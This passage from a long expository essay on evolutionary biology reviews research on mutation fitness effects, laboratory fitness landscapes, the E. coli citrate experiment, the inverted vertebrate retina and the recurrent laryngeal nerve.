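If mammals are more complex than insects, Fisher's model suggests that mutations should do more harm in mammals. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with genomes from 11 species and subspecies, including humans, mice, whales, wolves, flycatchers, bees and fruit flies. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so the researchers compared the frequencies of DNA changes that alter a protein with those of changes that do not. After allowing for past changes in population size, they used the difference to estimate how harmful new protein-altering mutations are.

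In mammals, between 22 and 47 percent of these mutations were strongly harmful, meaning that one copy lowers fitness by at least 1 percent. In insects and birds the figure was between 0 and 5.4 percent. The average loss of fitness was about 1.4 percent in humans and 0.014 percent in fruit flies.

Lin and colleagues consider this consistent with Fisher's model. But when they fitted the model to the data, the estimated number of traits per mutation tended to be lower in mammals, at 0.17 to 0.60, than in insects and birds, at 0.49 to 4.5. A mutation cannot affect 0.17 traits, so this number is at best an abstract index. The greater harm in mammals came from larger estimated effects, although effect size and the number of traits are hard to estimate separately. Most of the mammals also have smaller populations, in which selection is less effective. Fisher's model predicts that such populations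 are further from the optimum and have more strongly harmful mutations, whether or not the organisms are complex. Across all the animals, larger bodies and genomes were associated with more harmful mutations, but no trait showed a clear association with harm within mammals alone. The difference between the groups is convincing, but complexity is only one possible cause.

Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, compared genes within each species and also compared the species, using genomes from 10 mice, 69 fruit flies and 8 yeast. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how strongly selection acts against changes in each gene, based on the variants in the population and thousands of features such as the gene's activity and its protein's connections to other proteins. They then grouped the genes by this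 estimate and calculated the effects of mutations in each group.

Genes under the strongest selection tended to be more active and better connected, both common signs of pleiotropy. Mutations in them did the most harm, and the best-fitting model for this group included no beneficial mutations in any of the three species. This fits Fisher's model, though the argument is partly circular because the genes were grouped partly by activity and connections. When Yıldırım and James divided the genes into 10 or 15 groups, adaptation was fastest at intermediate levels of selection, but the pattern was inconsistent when they used only four groups.

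The comparison between species supported the model less. Average harm was greatest in fruit flies and least in yeast, with mice in between. Lin and colleagues had found much more harm in mice than in fruit flies, but Yıldırım and James multiplied the harm by population size, so the two results are not directly comparable. They estimated a higher rate of adaptation in yeast than in the two animals, as the cost of complexity predicts. Fisher's model seems to describe differences between genes better than differences between whole organisms.

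### From the model to the brain

Barbitoff and colleagues measured how many kinds of trait each gene affects in humans and mice. Among nearly 5,000 human genes in a catalogue of mostly rare inherited conditions, the median gene was linked to 11 broad categories of abnormality, and fewer than 6 percent were linked to only one. Most of the mutations in this catalogue damage a gene badly. In two large collections of data on common traits and diseases, the median gene was linked to only one or two groups of traits. These collections cover common variants, which usually have small effects, and they miss side effects too weak to detect. The contrast suggests that breaking a gene affects many more kinds of trait than slightly adjusting it.

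These figures cover all kinds of genes, not just those active in the brain. But the most pleiotropic genes in the catalogue of inherited conditions were active in a median of 30 tissues. Many genes that help build a brain also work elsewhere, so a mutation in one of them could improve the brain but harm another organ. Pleiotropy does not necessarily prevent adaptation, though. Barbitoff and colleagues found that highly pleiotropic genes were more likely than others to carry signs of recent beneficial change.

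The gene ASPM is a well-documented case. Its protein helps cells divide, including the cells that produce neurons in the embryo. People with two defective copies have primary microcephaly, a condition in which the brain is much smaller than normal, usually with little apparent effect outside the nervous system. In 2010 Pulvers and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that mice with shortened versions of the protein had slightly smaller brains than normal. The mice had also lost many of the cells that make eggs and sperm, so their ovaries and testes were much smaller and they were less fertile. Adding the human gene corrected both problems but did not make the brain larger than normal.

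The experiment shows that a gene needed for normal brain size can also be needed for reproduction. It does not show that every mutation in ASPM affects both, or that a mutation that enlarged the brain would reduce fertility. A change in DNA that controls the gene only in the embryo's brain might leave fertility unaffected.

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky have suggested that a single mutation affecting the brain gave humans Merge, the ability to combine words and phrases into larger units. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020) assesses this proposal using Orr's later work on the sizes of beneficial mutations. The paper argues that a mutation with a huge advantage would be more likely to spread if it arose, but so much less likely to arise that several mutations of moderate benefit are a more probable route. This argument is about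 probability and includes no evidence about which genes were involved.

Applying Fisher's formula to the brain requires knowing how many independent traits matter, how far the brain is from its optimum and how large its mutations are. Nobody has measured these, so it is a guess that a brain is more like the organism with 1,000 traits than the one with 10. Mutations of the brain are also unlikely to point in random directions. If development tends to enlarge many brain regions together, as the breeding experiments discussed later may help to show, changing the brain's overall size could be much easier than the formula implies, and changing one region much harder.

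## Laboratory measurements of fitness landscapes

For very short pieces of DNA, biologists can measure a fitness landscape instead of inventing one. They make nearly every possible variant, put each into a living cell and see which cells multiply fastest. Srivastava and colleagues trace the current interest in such experiments to a 2006 study by Weinreich and colleagues. It examined five mutations in an *E. coli* enzyme that together greatly increase antibiotic resistance. Weinreich's team built all 32 combinations. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them.

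Each additional DNA letter multiplies the number of variants by four. A nine-letter sequence has 262,144 variants, few enough for a laboratory to measure, but a 30-letter sequence has more than a billion billion.

### The folA landscape

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured the fitness of 99.7 percent of the possible variants of nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene folA. The gene encodes an enzyme that the bacterium needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The nine letters specify three neighbouring amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and mutations in these letters can make the enzyme resistant to the drug.

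The researchers used gene editing to put the variants into the bacterium's own chromosome. Because most variants ruin the enzyme, the researchers also added a substitute gene, which they switched on while making the bacteria and off before the test. They then grew the mixture in six parallel cultures for 14 hours, with enough trimethoprim to halve normal growth, and sequenced the DNA before and after. A variant whose share of the mixture grew had multiplied faster than average, and the size of the change gives its fitness relative to the normal gene. When the researchers grew 30 variants separately, the growth rates closely matched these estimates. But the method could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5 percent, and about 11 percent of neighbouring variants differ by less than that.

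About 93 percent of the variants produced no working enzyme. Papkou and colleagues kept the working variants and their immediate neighbours, which left a connected landscape of 135,178 variants with 514 peaks. Of these, 408 were less fit than the normal gene, and 74 were high peaks, with at least a hundred times the normal resistance.

Only 74 of the peaks, or 14 percent, were high, but when the researchers simulated a million adaptive walks from random starting points, 76.5 percent ended at one of them, after an average of 5.6 mutations. In more detailed simulations, where several mutants could compete at once, 73 percent of populations reached a high peak within 100,000 generations, and most of those took fewer than 10,000.

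High peaks were easier to reach than low ones because they had larger basins. A peak's basin is the set of genotypes from which some uphill path leads to it. The median high peak's basin covered 69 percent of the landscape, while the median low peak's contained 28 variants. The basins of the high peaks also overlapped almost completely. A thousand walks from the same starting variant reached about 30 different high peaks on average, so chance had a large influence on which high peak a population reached.

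Most of these walks had an unrealistic start, because nearly 87 percent of the variants in the landscape have a broken enzyme and bacteria carrying them would hardly grow in the drug. A population that starts with the normal gene has better prospects, since an adaptive walk only goes up and so cannot end at any of the 408 peaks below that gene. The 76.5 percent therefore describes the shape of the landscape and not the odds for a real infection. It also applies to only one environment, and Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* points out that a different dose or temperature would give a different landscape.

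### Is folA typical?

Papkou and colleagues suggested that adaptation on rugged landscapes may be easier than biologists commonly think. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether the result holds elsewhere. They first repeated the simulation and got almost the same figure, then used all 261,382 measured variants, including the broken ones that Papkou's team had left out. The resulting landscape had 4,055 peaks, and 69.1 percent of walks ended on the highest 14 percent of them.

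This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the smaller landscape already contained almost every working variant and all its measured neighbours, so nearly all the additional peaks are variants with a broken enzyme. The highest 14 percent now contains 567 peaks, enough to include all 514 from the smaller landscape, even those worse than the normal gene. A walk could therefore count as a success just by reaching a working enzyme. Many of the additional peaks may also be due to measurement error, which tends to make landscapes look more rugged than they are.

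Li and Zhang compared folA with five other landscapes. In four of the six, the original researchers had measured a property such as binding strength as a stand-in for fitness. The last column of the table compares each landscape's number of peaks with the average number after randomly shuffling its fitness values among the variants.

| Landscape | Property measured | Variants | Peaks | Share of peaks in shuffled landscape |
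|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* folA gene | Growth in trimethoprim | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| *E. coli* sequence that helps start protein production | Protein production | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
| Yeast transfer RNA gene | Fitness | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| Coronavirus spike protein | Binding to a human receptor | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | Brightness | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
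| Streptococcal protein GB1 | Binding to antibodies | 149,362 | 182 | 9% |

The share of walks that reached the highest 14 percent of peaks ranged from 32.4 percent, for the fluorescent protein, to 96.9 percent. So a disproportionately large share of walks reached high peaks in all six landscapes, but not always a majority. Even on House of Cards landscapes, where fitness is random, the share was about 25 percent.

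Papkou's team attributed the success of the folA walks to the larger basins of higher peaks. Li and Zhang also found that higher peaks had larger basins in all six landscapes, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.97. The correlation was strongest for the fluorescent protein, where the fewest walks succeeded. A large basin does not guarantee that many populations reach its peak, because a population inside it may still climb to a lower one.

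Li and Zhang think ruggedness matters much more than the correlation between peak height and basin size. On simulated Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, which combine a general slope with random variation, the share of walks reaching high peaks fell from 96 to 26 percent as they increased the random part. In a statistical analysis of these simulations, ruggedness had about 63 times as much influence as the correlation.

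The real landscapes follow this pattern less closely. The fluorescent protein's landscape has far fewer peaks than its shuffled version, yet walks on it did only half as well as walks on the full folA landscape. This may be partly because fewer routes are available, as each fluorescent variant has 13 neighbours and each folA variant has 27. Li and Zhang also compared each real landscape with simulated ones of the same size and similar ruggedness. Walks on the real landscape usually did about as well or worse, so the comparison gave no sign that real genes are unusually easy to improve.

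Li and Zhang also showed that the folA landscape is smoother than it had seemed, which makes the success of the walks much less surprising. Papkou's team had calculated that a completely random landscape would have about as many peaks as the 514 they found. They assumed that each working variant had a 1 in 28 chance of being fitter than all 27 of its neighbours. But on average about nine of those neighbours have a broken enzyme and are certain to be less fit, so the chance is higher and a random landscape would have more peaks. Li and Zhang calculated that 514 peaks is 35 percent of the number expected in a random landscape if only the working variants are shuffled, and 9 percent if all variants are.

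### Citrate and the replay experiments

A measured landscape shows every route through a tiny region, while long evolution experiments involve the whole genome but show only the routes that populations take. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* they have since passed through more than 70,000 generations. Each day the researchers move 1 percent of each population to fresh medium. They freeze samples every 500 generations, which lets them restart evolution from an earlier point.

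The medium contains a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, partly because it does not then make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. After about 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved this ability, and its numbers later increased several-fold. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) report in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that none of the other 11 had done the same after more than 65,000 generations.

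The population may have had a very rare mutation that could have happened in any of the 12 populations at any time, or the ability to use citrate may have depended on mutations this population had already acquired. To find out, Lenski's group thawed bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. They tested 270 clones, and 13 produced citrate users. All 13 clones came from generation 20,000 or later, which supports the second explanation.

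In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found that the ability to grow on citrate appeared when a bacterium duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. The duplication placed the gene for the citrate carrier beside a switch that is active when oxygen is present. When the researchers built this arrangement into a related bacterium that could not use citrate, the new strain took more than 60 hours after running out of glucose to begin growing on citrate, and then grew poorly. In the original experiment, it would have been moved to fresh medium long before that. The strain still had an advantage of about 1 percent over its parent, and extra copies of the arrangement made growth on citrate much stronger.

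The researchers then put many copies of the new arrangement into four different bacteria. The original ancestor and members of two other lineages in the population grew slowly and erratically on citrate, while a bacterium from the lineage that had evolved citrate use grew much better. This is direct evidence of epistasis between the new arrangement and earlier mutations. The researchers could not rule out that the earlier mutations also made DNA rearrangements more common. But the citrate users in the replays had switched on the carrier gene through several kinds of mutation, so the ability did not depend on one particular rearrangement.

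The earlier mutations did not have to be harmful, so this was not necessarily a valley crossing. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies an earlier mutation that helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of glucose use. The same mutation later helped keep the first, weak citrate users from dying out. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) studied why the ability took so long to evolve in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. As Blount, Lenski and Losos summarise this work, citrate use was slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but bacteria with much more useful mutations for growing on glucose would have outcompeted any citrate user. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful, until later ones made it slightly beneficial again.

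The 11 other populations are therefore not necessarily at a local peak. Other researchers have since obtained citrate-using *E. coli* through long and intense selection for that ability, so it can evolve again, though with difficulty. The experiment is better evidence of path dependence, in which the order of earlier events affects the outcome. The new ability also changed the environment. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) reports that citrate users released substances that both they and the remaining glucose users evolved to eat. A population that had depended on one limiting food now had at least five, so previously useless mutations could become beneficial.

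History mattered less in another experiment, in which researchers took bacteria from all 12 populations after 2,000 generations and gave them maltose, a different sugar. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first but was similar after 1,000 generations on it. In a third case, one lineage in a population beat a fitter rival, and did so repeatedly when researchers replayed the contest. An interaction between two genes made the winning lineage more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations.

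### From microbes to brains

A nine-letter landscape is a poor model of an organ that depends on thousands of genes. Even for growth on citrate, a preliminary screen in *Probing the deep genetic basis of a novel trait in Escherichia coli* (Jagdish, Morris and colleagues, 2020) identified 111 genes that are probably necessary. A peak among the folA variants may not be a peak in the whole genome, and even a high one could be far below the fitness that changes to other genes would allow. Li and Zhang say it is unclear whether their findings apply to landscapes with many more variable sites, and their percentages cannot be used to estimate how often brain evolution gets stuck.

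Large animals also have smaller populations than bacteria, so a particular mutation arises less often. In a population of 100 million *E. coli*, a particular DNA letter mutates in some cell about once every 45 generations. In a population of 10,000 large animals, each with two copies of the gene and a mutation rate of one in 100 million, it mutates in some animal about once every 5,000 generations. Papkou and colleagues found that a smaller population made little difference to whether walks reached high folA peaks. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which populations of intermediate size often reached higher first peaks than very large ones. Large animals may therefore not end up at worse peaks than bacteria, but they would take far longer to reach them.

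The folA experiment also selected for only one trait, growth in trimethoprim, and a mutation that made the enzyme resistant helped immediately. A mutation affecting the brain usually acts through the embryo's development. Blount, Lenski and Losos mostly set development aside because it matters less in single-celled microbes. Experiments on microbes cannot show whether development makes a better brain easier or harder to evolve.

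The citrate result shows that a feature can be missing from most lineages and still be possible and useful. Microbiologists had long treated the inability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen as a defining trait of *E. coli*, and anyone who saw only the 11 populations without the ability might have concluded that it was impossible or useless. Similarly, the absence of a brain feature in all mammals is weak evidence that the feature could not work, because all mammals inherited much of their brain from the same ancestors. Blount, Lenski and Losos find that closely related lineages tend to evolve similar solutions and that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have been apart. A distant relative that solved the same problem differently is therefore much more informative than another mammal.

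## Comparative anatomy of the inverted retina

Octopuses and squid are distant relatives of vertebrates, but their eyes look much like ours, with a lens at the front and a light-sensitive sheet, the retina, at the back. The two groups evolved these eyes independently, since their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye, according to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025). In a squid's eye, light falls directly on the light-sensitive cells, or photoreceptors, whereas in a vertebrate's eye they are at the back of the retina and point away from the light. Biologists therefore call the vertebrate retina inverted. Many of them regard it as a clear case of a poor design that evolution has been unable to correct, while others deny that the design is poor.

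### Two kinds of camera eye

Light entering a human retina first crosses the nerve fibres that lead to the brain. It then passes through the ganglion cells those fibres belong to and several kinds of intermediate neuron before it reaches the photoreceptors. These are the rods, which work in dim light, and the cones, which provide daylight and colour vision. Behind them is the pigment epithelium, a single layer of dark cells. *A Comparative Analysis of the Camera-like Eyes of Jumping Spiders and Humans* reports ten layers in all. Only five remain at the fovea, the small pit that provides our sharpest vision.

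Blood vessels also lie in the path of the light. Because the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina, they have to pass back through it to reach the brain. They all do this at the blind spot, which has no photoreceptors. People rarely notice it, partly because each eye sees what falls on the other's blind spot.

A squid's nerve fibres leave from behind the photoreceptors, so it has no blind spot. Its retina is also much simpler than a vertebrate's. Gavriouchkina and colleagues measured gene activity in about 15,000 retinal cells from bobtail squid and found only four cell types, two of them photoreceptors, while a vertebrate retina can contain more than a hundred types of neuron. The squid processes images in the optic lobes of its brain, where the team found 26 major cell populations. A century ago the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed that the outer part of these lobes resembles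 the inner layers of a vertebrate retina, and he named it the "deep retina". Because the two eyes also differ in where their images are processed, it is hard to attribute any difference in performance to the inversion alone.

### How a folded tube produces an inverted eye

Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, trace the inversion to how the brain forms in the embryo. The brain begins as a flat plate of cells on the embryo's surface. In the distant ancestors of vertebrates, photoreceptors in this region pointed outwards. When the plate rolled up into the neural tube, its outer surface became the tube's lining, so the photoreceptors pointed into the hollow centre. This did little harm, because these animals were almost transparent and used light only to set their daily rhythms and sometimes to escape a passing shadow.

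In a vertebrate embryo, the wall of the neural tube bulges out on each side of the head to form a hollow ball on a stalk. The outer half of the ball then folds inward to form a cup with two layers. The layer lining the cup becomes the retina, and the one behind it becomes the pigment epithelium. The photoreceptors still point towards the ball's former hollow centre, now a narrow gap between the two layers, and therefore away from the light. A squid has no neural tube, and its eye forms from a patch of skin that sinks inward, so the surface that faced the light continues to face it.

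But the tube does not make inversion inevitable. Photoreceptors lining a hollow ball point inward, so those on the near wall point away from incoming light and those on the far wall point towards it. Some lizards have a third eye on top of the head, called the parietal eye, which also grows out of the neural tube. Its retina forms on the far wall and is not inverted. The retinas of the paired eyes are inverted because they form on the near wall.

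*A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) proposes a different history, in which a flat light-sensitive patch bulges outward until it is a transparent ball on a stalk, with about 73 percent of its photoreceptors in the back half. A dark layer then grows over the outside of the back half. The photoreceptors there face outward, so light can now reach them only from behind, through the inside of the ball. This geometry would produce an inverted retina, but it doesn't match the embryo, in which the retina forms from the front of the ball.

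### The median-eye hypothesis

In 2026 the biologists George Kafetzis, Michael Bok, Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson proposed that both our retinas evolved from a single eye in the middle of an ancestor's head. Scientific Frontline's *One‑eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes* (2026) reports that, in their view, the same eye also became the pineal gland, which produces the hormone melatonin and helps regulate sleep.

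Animals have two main kinds of photoreceptor, ciliary and rhabdomeric, which use different proteins to detect light. According to the preprint *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry*, the ancestral pattern was rhabdomeric photoreceptors in paired eyes at the sides of the head and ciliary ones in simple organs in the middle. The vertebrate retina is unusual because it combines the two. Its rods and cones are ciliary, while its ganglion cells and some of its intermediate neurons appear to descend from rhabdomeric photoreceptors. The preprint proposes that a burrow-dwelling ancestor lost its paired eyes but kept a median organ that already contained both kinds.

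Zimmer (2026) recounts the rest of the scenario in the *New York Times*. About 560 million years ago, this animal sat mostly buried in the seabed and filtered food from the water. A light-sensitive patch on top of its head tracked day and night and helped it keep its head at the right height. Some of its descendants took up swimming, and cups formed on either side of the patch. The cups sensed the direction of light, which helped the animals stay upright. The cups later moved to the sides of the head and began to form images.

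*Cis-regulatory basis of sister cell type divergence in the vertebrate retina* had already suggested part of this idea, that the paired eyes might have reused the genes that build a parietal eye. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who was not involved in the 2026 work, told Zimmer that the idea was compelling but "the jury is still out". He suggested comparing cells of the pineal gland and the retina in many species, since a shared origin should have left deep molecular similarities. Baden's group has begun to do this in zebrafish. Fossils complicate the idea, because some of the earliest known vertebrates, from 518 million years ago, seem to have had two pairs of eyes with lenses, one at the sides of the head and one on top. Nilsson speculates that a duplication of the whole genome produced the extra pair.

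If the hypothesis is right, much of the retina's circuitry is older than image-forming vision and first served an animal for which it hardly mattered which way the photoreceptors faced. That would explain how the inverted layout could arise without being good for seeing, but it leaves open whether the layout impairs vision now.

### What the inversion costs today

Richard Dawkins made the best-known case against the inverted retina in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), arguing that any engineer would point the photocells towards the light and lead the wires out of the back. He admitted that the light probably loses little passing through the wiring, and that he objected mainly on principle. Cisek and Hayden also call the retina backwards and see nothing adaptive in that arrangement, but they give no measurement of the harm.

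The most direct measurements concern Müller cells, support cells that span the retina's thickness of about 0.15 millimetres. Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, removed the photoreceptors from freshly dissected guinea pig eyes and shone green laser light through the remaining layers. The light came out in a regular pattern of bright spots at the positions of the Müller cells. These cells have a refractive index of about 1.380, compared with 1.358 for the neurons around them. A glass fibre traps light through the same kind of difference between its core and its coating.

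The researchers then held single Müller cells between the ends of two optical fibres and measured how much light crossed from one fibre to the other. With a cell in place, about as much light crossed as when the fibres touched. When the researchers misaligned the fibres, up to nine times as much light crossed with the cell as without it. Earlier work had found that the retina scatters only 1 to 5 percent of incoming light back out of the eye, and Franze and colleagues think Müller cells may explain why it scatters so little. Total scattering is probably at least twice as high, because tissue scatters light mostly forwards.

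The review *Glia Regulate the Development, Function, and Plasticity of the Visual System* reports that, in later experiments, Müller cells in an isolated retina channelled red and green light to the cones and let blue and violet light leak out to the rods, but that nobody had yet shown that this affects vision in a living eye. *In vivo cellular-resolution imaging of retina* describes signs that monkey and human retinas also guide light, and notes that there are still few studies of Müller cells in living eyes.

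Reichenbach, Agte and Francke subtitled *How light traverses the inverted vertebrate retina* "No flaw of nature", but the experiments support a weaker conclusion. Müller cells guide light through the tissue in front of the photoreceptors, and can at best deliver the light that would have arrived without that tissue. They are therefore evidence that the inversion does little harm, not that it helps. Sorting light by colour could be a benefit, if living eyes do it.

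Other features of the retina suggest that the tissue in front does impair vision. At the fovea, where sharpness matters most, the neurons and vessels are pushed aside. In mice and other nocturnal mammals, the DNA in the rods' nuclei is arranged unusually, so that it scatters light forwards instead of sideways. *Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina and behavioral sensitivity* found that this improves the animals' sensitivity to contrast in dim light. If the rods faced the other way, their nuclei would be behind the light-sensitive parts and could not blur the image. Still, eagles have the sharpest eyesight yet measured, and their retinas are inverted, so the impairment cannot be very large.

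### Possible advantages

An inverted retina may save space. A lens needs some distance to focus light, and the inverted layout puts neurons in that gap, which would otherwise hold only clear jelly. In an eye 1 millimetre across with a layer of neurons 0.1 millimetres thick, moving the layer behind the photoreceptors while keeping the same focal distance would increase the eye's volume by about 73 percent. In a human eye, 24 millimetres across, moving the same layer would add only 2.5 percent. The benefit is therefore substantial for a fish larva but trivial for us. It also depends on images being processed inside the eye, because a squid processes them in its brain and so avoids the extra bulk.

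Baden and Nilsson had made a similar case in 2022 in *Is Our Retina Really Upside Down?*, arguing that the space in front of the photoreceptors is a convenient place for early visual processing and that evolution has removed nearly all the drawbacks of using it. Processing in the eye also reduces the number of fibres needed. A human eye has more than 100 million photoreceptors but sends only about a million fibres to the brain.

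The inverted layout also keeps photoreceptors in contact with the pigment epithelium. *Rod photoreceptors have a dual dependency on both aerobic glycolysis and OXPHOS* describes a model in which glucose passes through this layer from the blood vessels behind it, and the photoreceptors return lactate, which the layer uses as fuel. The pigment epithelium also renews the light-detecting molecule, which changes shape when it absorbs light and cannot respond again until its shape is restored. If vertebrate photoreceptors pointed at the lens with the pigment epithelium still against their tips, this dark layer would block the light.

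Squid and octopuses, however, restore the molecule with a light-driven protein. *Rapid RGR-dependent visual pigment recycling* reports that even in vertebrates, cones can renew their pigment with help from Müller cells, although rods cannot. The need for a dark layer at the back is thus a trade-off for eyes with vertebrate chemistry, not a physical limit on all eyes.

### Blood vessels, and birds that do without them

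The inversion also makes it harder to supply the retina with oxygen, because any vessels serving the neurons in front of the photoreceptors are in the way of the light. The retinas of most vertebrates have no vessels inside them and depend on oxygen diffusing from behind, which limits how thick they can be. In *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye*, Damsgaard, Lauridsen and colleagues compared 53 species of bony fishes, a group they define to include land vertebrates. They estimated that the common ancestor, about 425 million years ago, had a vessel-free retina 0.19 millimetres thick. Retinal thickness has since doubled on six separate occasions, making room for more photoreceptors and neurons.

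Different lineages evolved different ways to supply the retina with extra oxygen. Many fish have a dense bed of vessels behind the retina and a form of haemoglobin that releases its oxygen in acid. Together these can raise oxygen pressure to more than eight times its level in air. Vessels inside the retina evolved at least twice among ray-finned fishes and three times among mammals, and at least five mammal lineages later lost them completely. Among 19 species of ray-finned fish, those whose haemoglobin released more oxygen in acid had fewer vessels on the front of the retina. This fits the idea that such vessels spoil the image and that animals keep them only when they have no better oxygen supply.

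Birds have excellent sight and thick retinas that contain no blood vessels. Instead they have the pecten, a comb-shaped structure full of blood vessels that projects into the jelly of the eye. Since the 17th century, anatomists have proposed about 30 functions for it, and the usual view was that it supplied oxygen. Quanta Magazine's *How the Bird Eye Was Pushed to an Evolutionary Extreme* (2026) describes how the physiologist Christian Damsgaard and his team tested this by placing tiny oxygen sensors in the retinas of zebra finches, pigeons and chickens. They found no oxygen in the inner retina. Aarhus University's *Bird retinas function without oxygen* reports that roughly half of the retina is oxygen-free.

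The team then mapped the activity of thousands of genes across thin slices of retina. In the inner layers, the genes for breaking down glucose without oxygen were active. This process yields about a fifteenth as much energy per molecule as breaking it down with oxygen. Radioactively labelled sugar showed that the retina takes up far more glucose than the rest of the brain. Genes for transporting glucose and lactate were highly active in the pecten, so the researchers concluded that it brings in sugar and carries away waste. Turtles and caimans had normal oxygen levels in their retinas, which suggests that the system arose in the dinosaur lineage after its split from the crocodile lineage.

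It is not yet clear how the inner retina meets its energy needs. If it takes up 2.5 times as much glucose as other brain tissue, as *Quanta* reports, but gets only a fifteenth as much energy from each molecule, it obtains about a sixth as much energy as the same amount of brain. Either it needs surprisingly little energy or it has another source. Michael Berenbrink, who co-wrote a commentary on the study, told The Transmitter (*Inner retina of birds powers sight sans oxygen*, 2026) that the proposed model was still a hypothesis, though the best available, and that future work could measure how much energy the pathway provides. The finding that the inner retina lacks oxygen is better established because the team measured it directly, though not in any migratory species.

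The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) interprets the mirror-like layer behind many vertebrates' retinas as another remedy for the inversion. The layer gives photoreceptors a second chance to catch light and makes a cat's eyes shine at night. It seems to have evolved dozens of times. But a mirror would help almost any eye in dim light, and many moths have one although their photoreceptors are not inverted. The repeated changes in blood supply are better evidence that the inversion is a disadvantage, because they are linked much more specifically to the inverted layout.

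### Whether selection ever favoured the inversion

A layout can be useful now without having evolved for that use, so neither Müller cells nor the space saved in small eyes can show why the retina became inverted. Explaining its origin requires evidence about early vertebrates and their relatives.

Lamb (2009), in *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception*, argues that selection favoured the folding of the hollow ball into a cup. In the ancestors of vertebrates, light-detecting molecules became better at triggering a signal, but light could no longer reset them, so they needed nearby pigment cells to do it. As these animals moved into deeper, darker water, they would have benefited from packing more photoreceptors into the same area, but the pigment cells took up room among them. Folding the ball inward solved this by putting the photoreceptors in one layer and the pigment cells in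 another directly behind it.

Lamb points to hagfish, deep-water animals whose folded, two-layered eyes form no image. Hagfish show that such an eye can exist without sharp vision. They are weaker evidence that this kind of eye evolved before sharp vision did, because hagfish may descend from animals with better eyes. Lamb says his account involves a good deal of speculation.

Oomens objects that Lamb's account begins after the neural tube has formed, so it does not explain the original direction of the photoreceptors. This is correct, but both explanations could be true. The photoreceptors may have come to point inward simply because the tube folded, as Cisek and Hayden believe, and selection may then have favoured an eye that kept them pointing that way. Either way, the benefit had nothing to do with forming a good image.

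### Whether it could now be reversed

Cisek and Hayden argue that natural selection could not turn the photoreceptors around without wrecking the later steps that build the visual circuits. This is plausible, but an embryo can grow a retina with its layers reversed. In 1965, Jane and Alfred Coulombre reported that when they removed the retina from the eyes of chick embryos and put a small piece back, the pigment epithelium turned into a new retina with the photoreceptors nearest the lens.

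Development can therefore produce a reversed retina, but it would probably work badly. The new retina in the chicks used up the pigment epithelium, which vertebrate rods depend on. People whose retinas detach from this layer lose sight in the detached part, and the photoreceptors there begin to die. A mutant with reversed photoreceptors would probably need new ways to renew its pigment, supply nutrients and route its nerve fibres before it could see as well as its parents. As in the two-gene example, the intermediate forms lie in a fitness valley.

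No vertebrate is known to have reversed the retinas of its paired eyes, although the group is more than 500 million years old and has tens of thousands of living species. They all inherited the layout from the same ancestor, but each lineage has had its own chance to change it. Over the same period, vertebrates repeatedly gained and lost retinal blood vessels, which shows that the eye can change a great deal when useful mutations are available. The lack of any reversal could mean that the fitness valley between the two layouts is deep. It could also mean that a reversed eye would be hardly any better, since selection for it would then be weak even if the valley were shallow.

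## Comparative anatomy of the recurrent laryngeal nerve and other embryonic legacies

It is hard to tell whether the retina would be better with the other layout. The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a simpler case because it is plainly longer than it needs to be. It controls most of the muscles of the larynx, or voice box, which produces the voice and keeps food out of the windpipe. The larynx is at the top of the neck, close to the brain, but the nerve goes through the chest to reach it.

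### The route and its cause

The nerve's fibres leave the skull inside the vagus, a large nerve that runs from the brain to the heart, lungs and gut. They pass the larynx and continue down the neck. On the right they leave the vagus at the subclavian artery, which supplies the arm, loop under it and climb back up to the larynx. On the left they go further down and loop under the arch of the aorta, the body's main artery. *Neurological Complications in Thyroid Surgery* gives the distance from the loop to the larynx as 5 to 6 centimetres on the right and about 12 on the left. The fibres also cover this distance on the way down, so the detour is roughly 11 centimetres on the right and 24 on the left.

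The recurrent laryngeal nerve takes a long route because of how the embryo develops. Early on, the embryo's throat has a series of ridges called pharyngeal arches, much like those that become gills in a fish. Each main arch has its own artery. The future laryngeal nerve passes behind the artery of the sixth arch to reach the tissue that will form the larynx. At this stage the heart is just below the head, so this route is about as short as any other. As the neck grows, the heart and its arteries move down into the chest. The nerve is caught behind an artery, so it lengthens to stay connected to the larynx.

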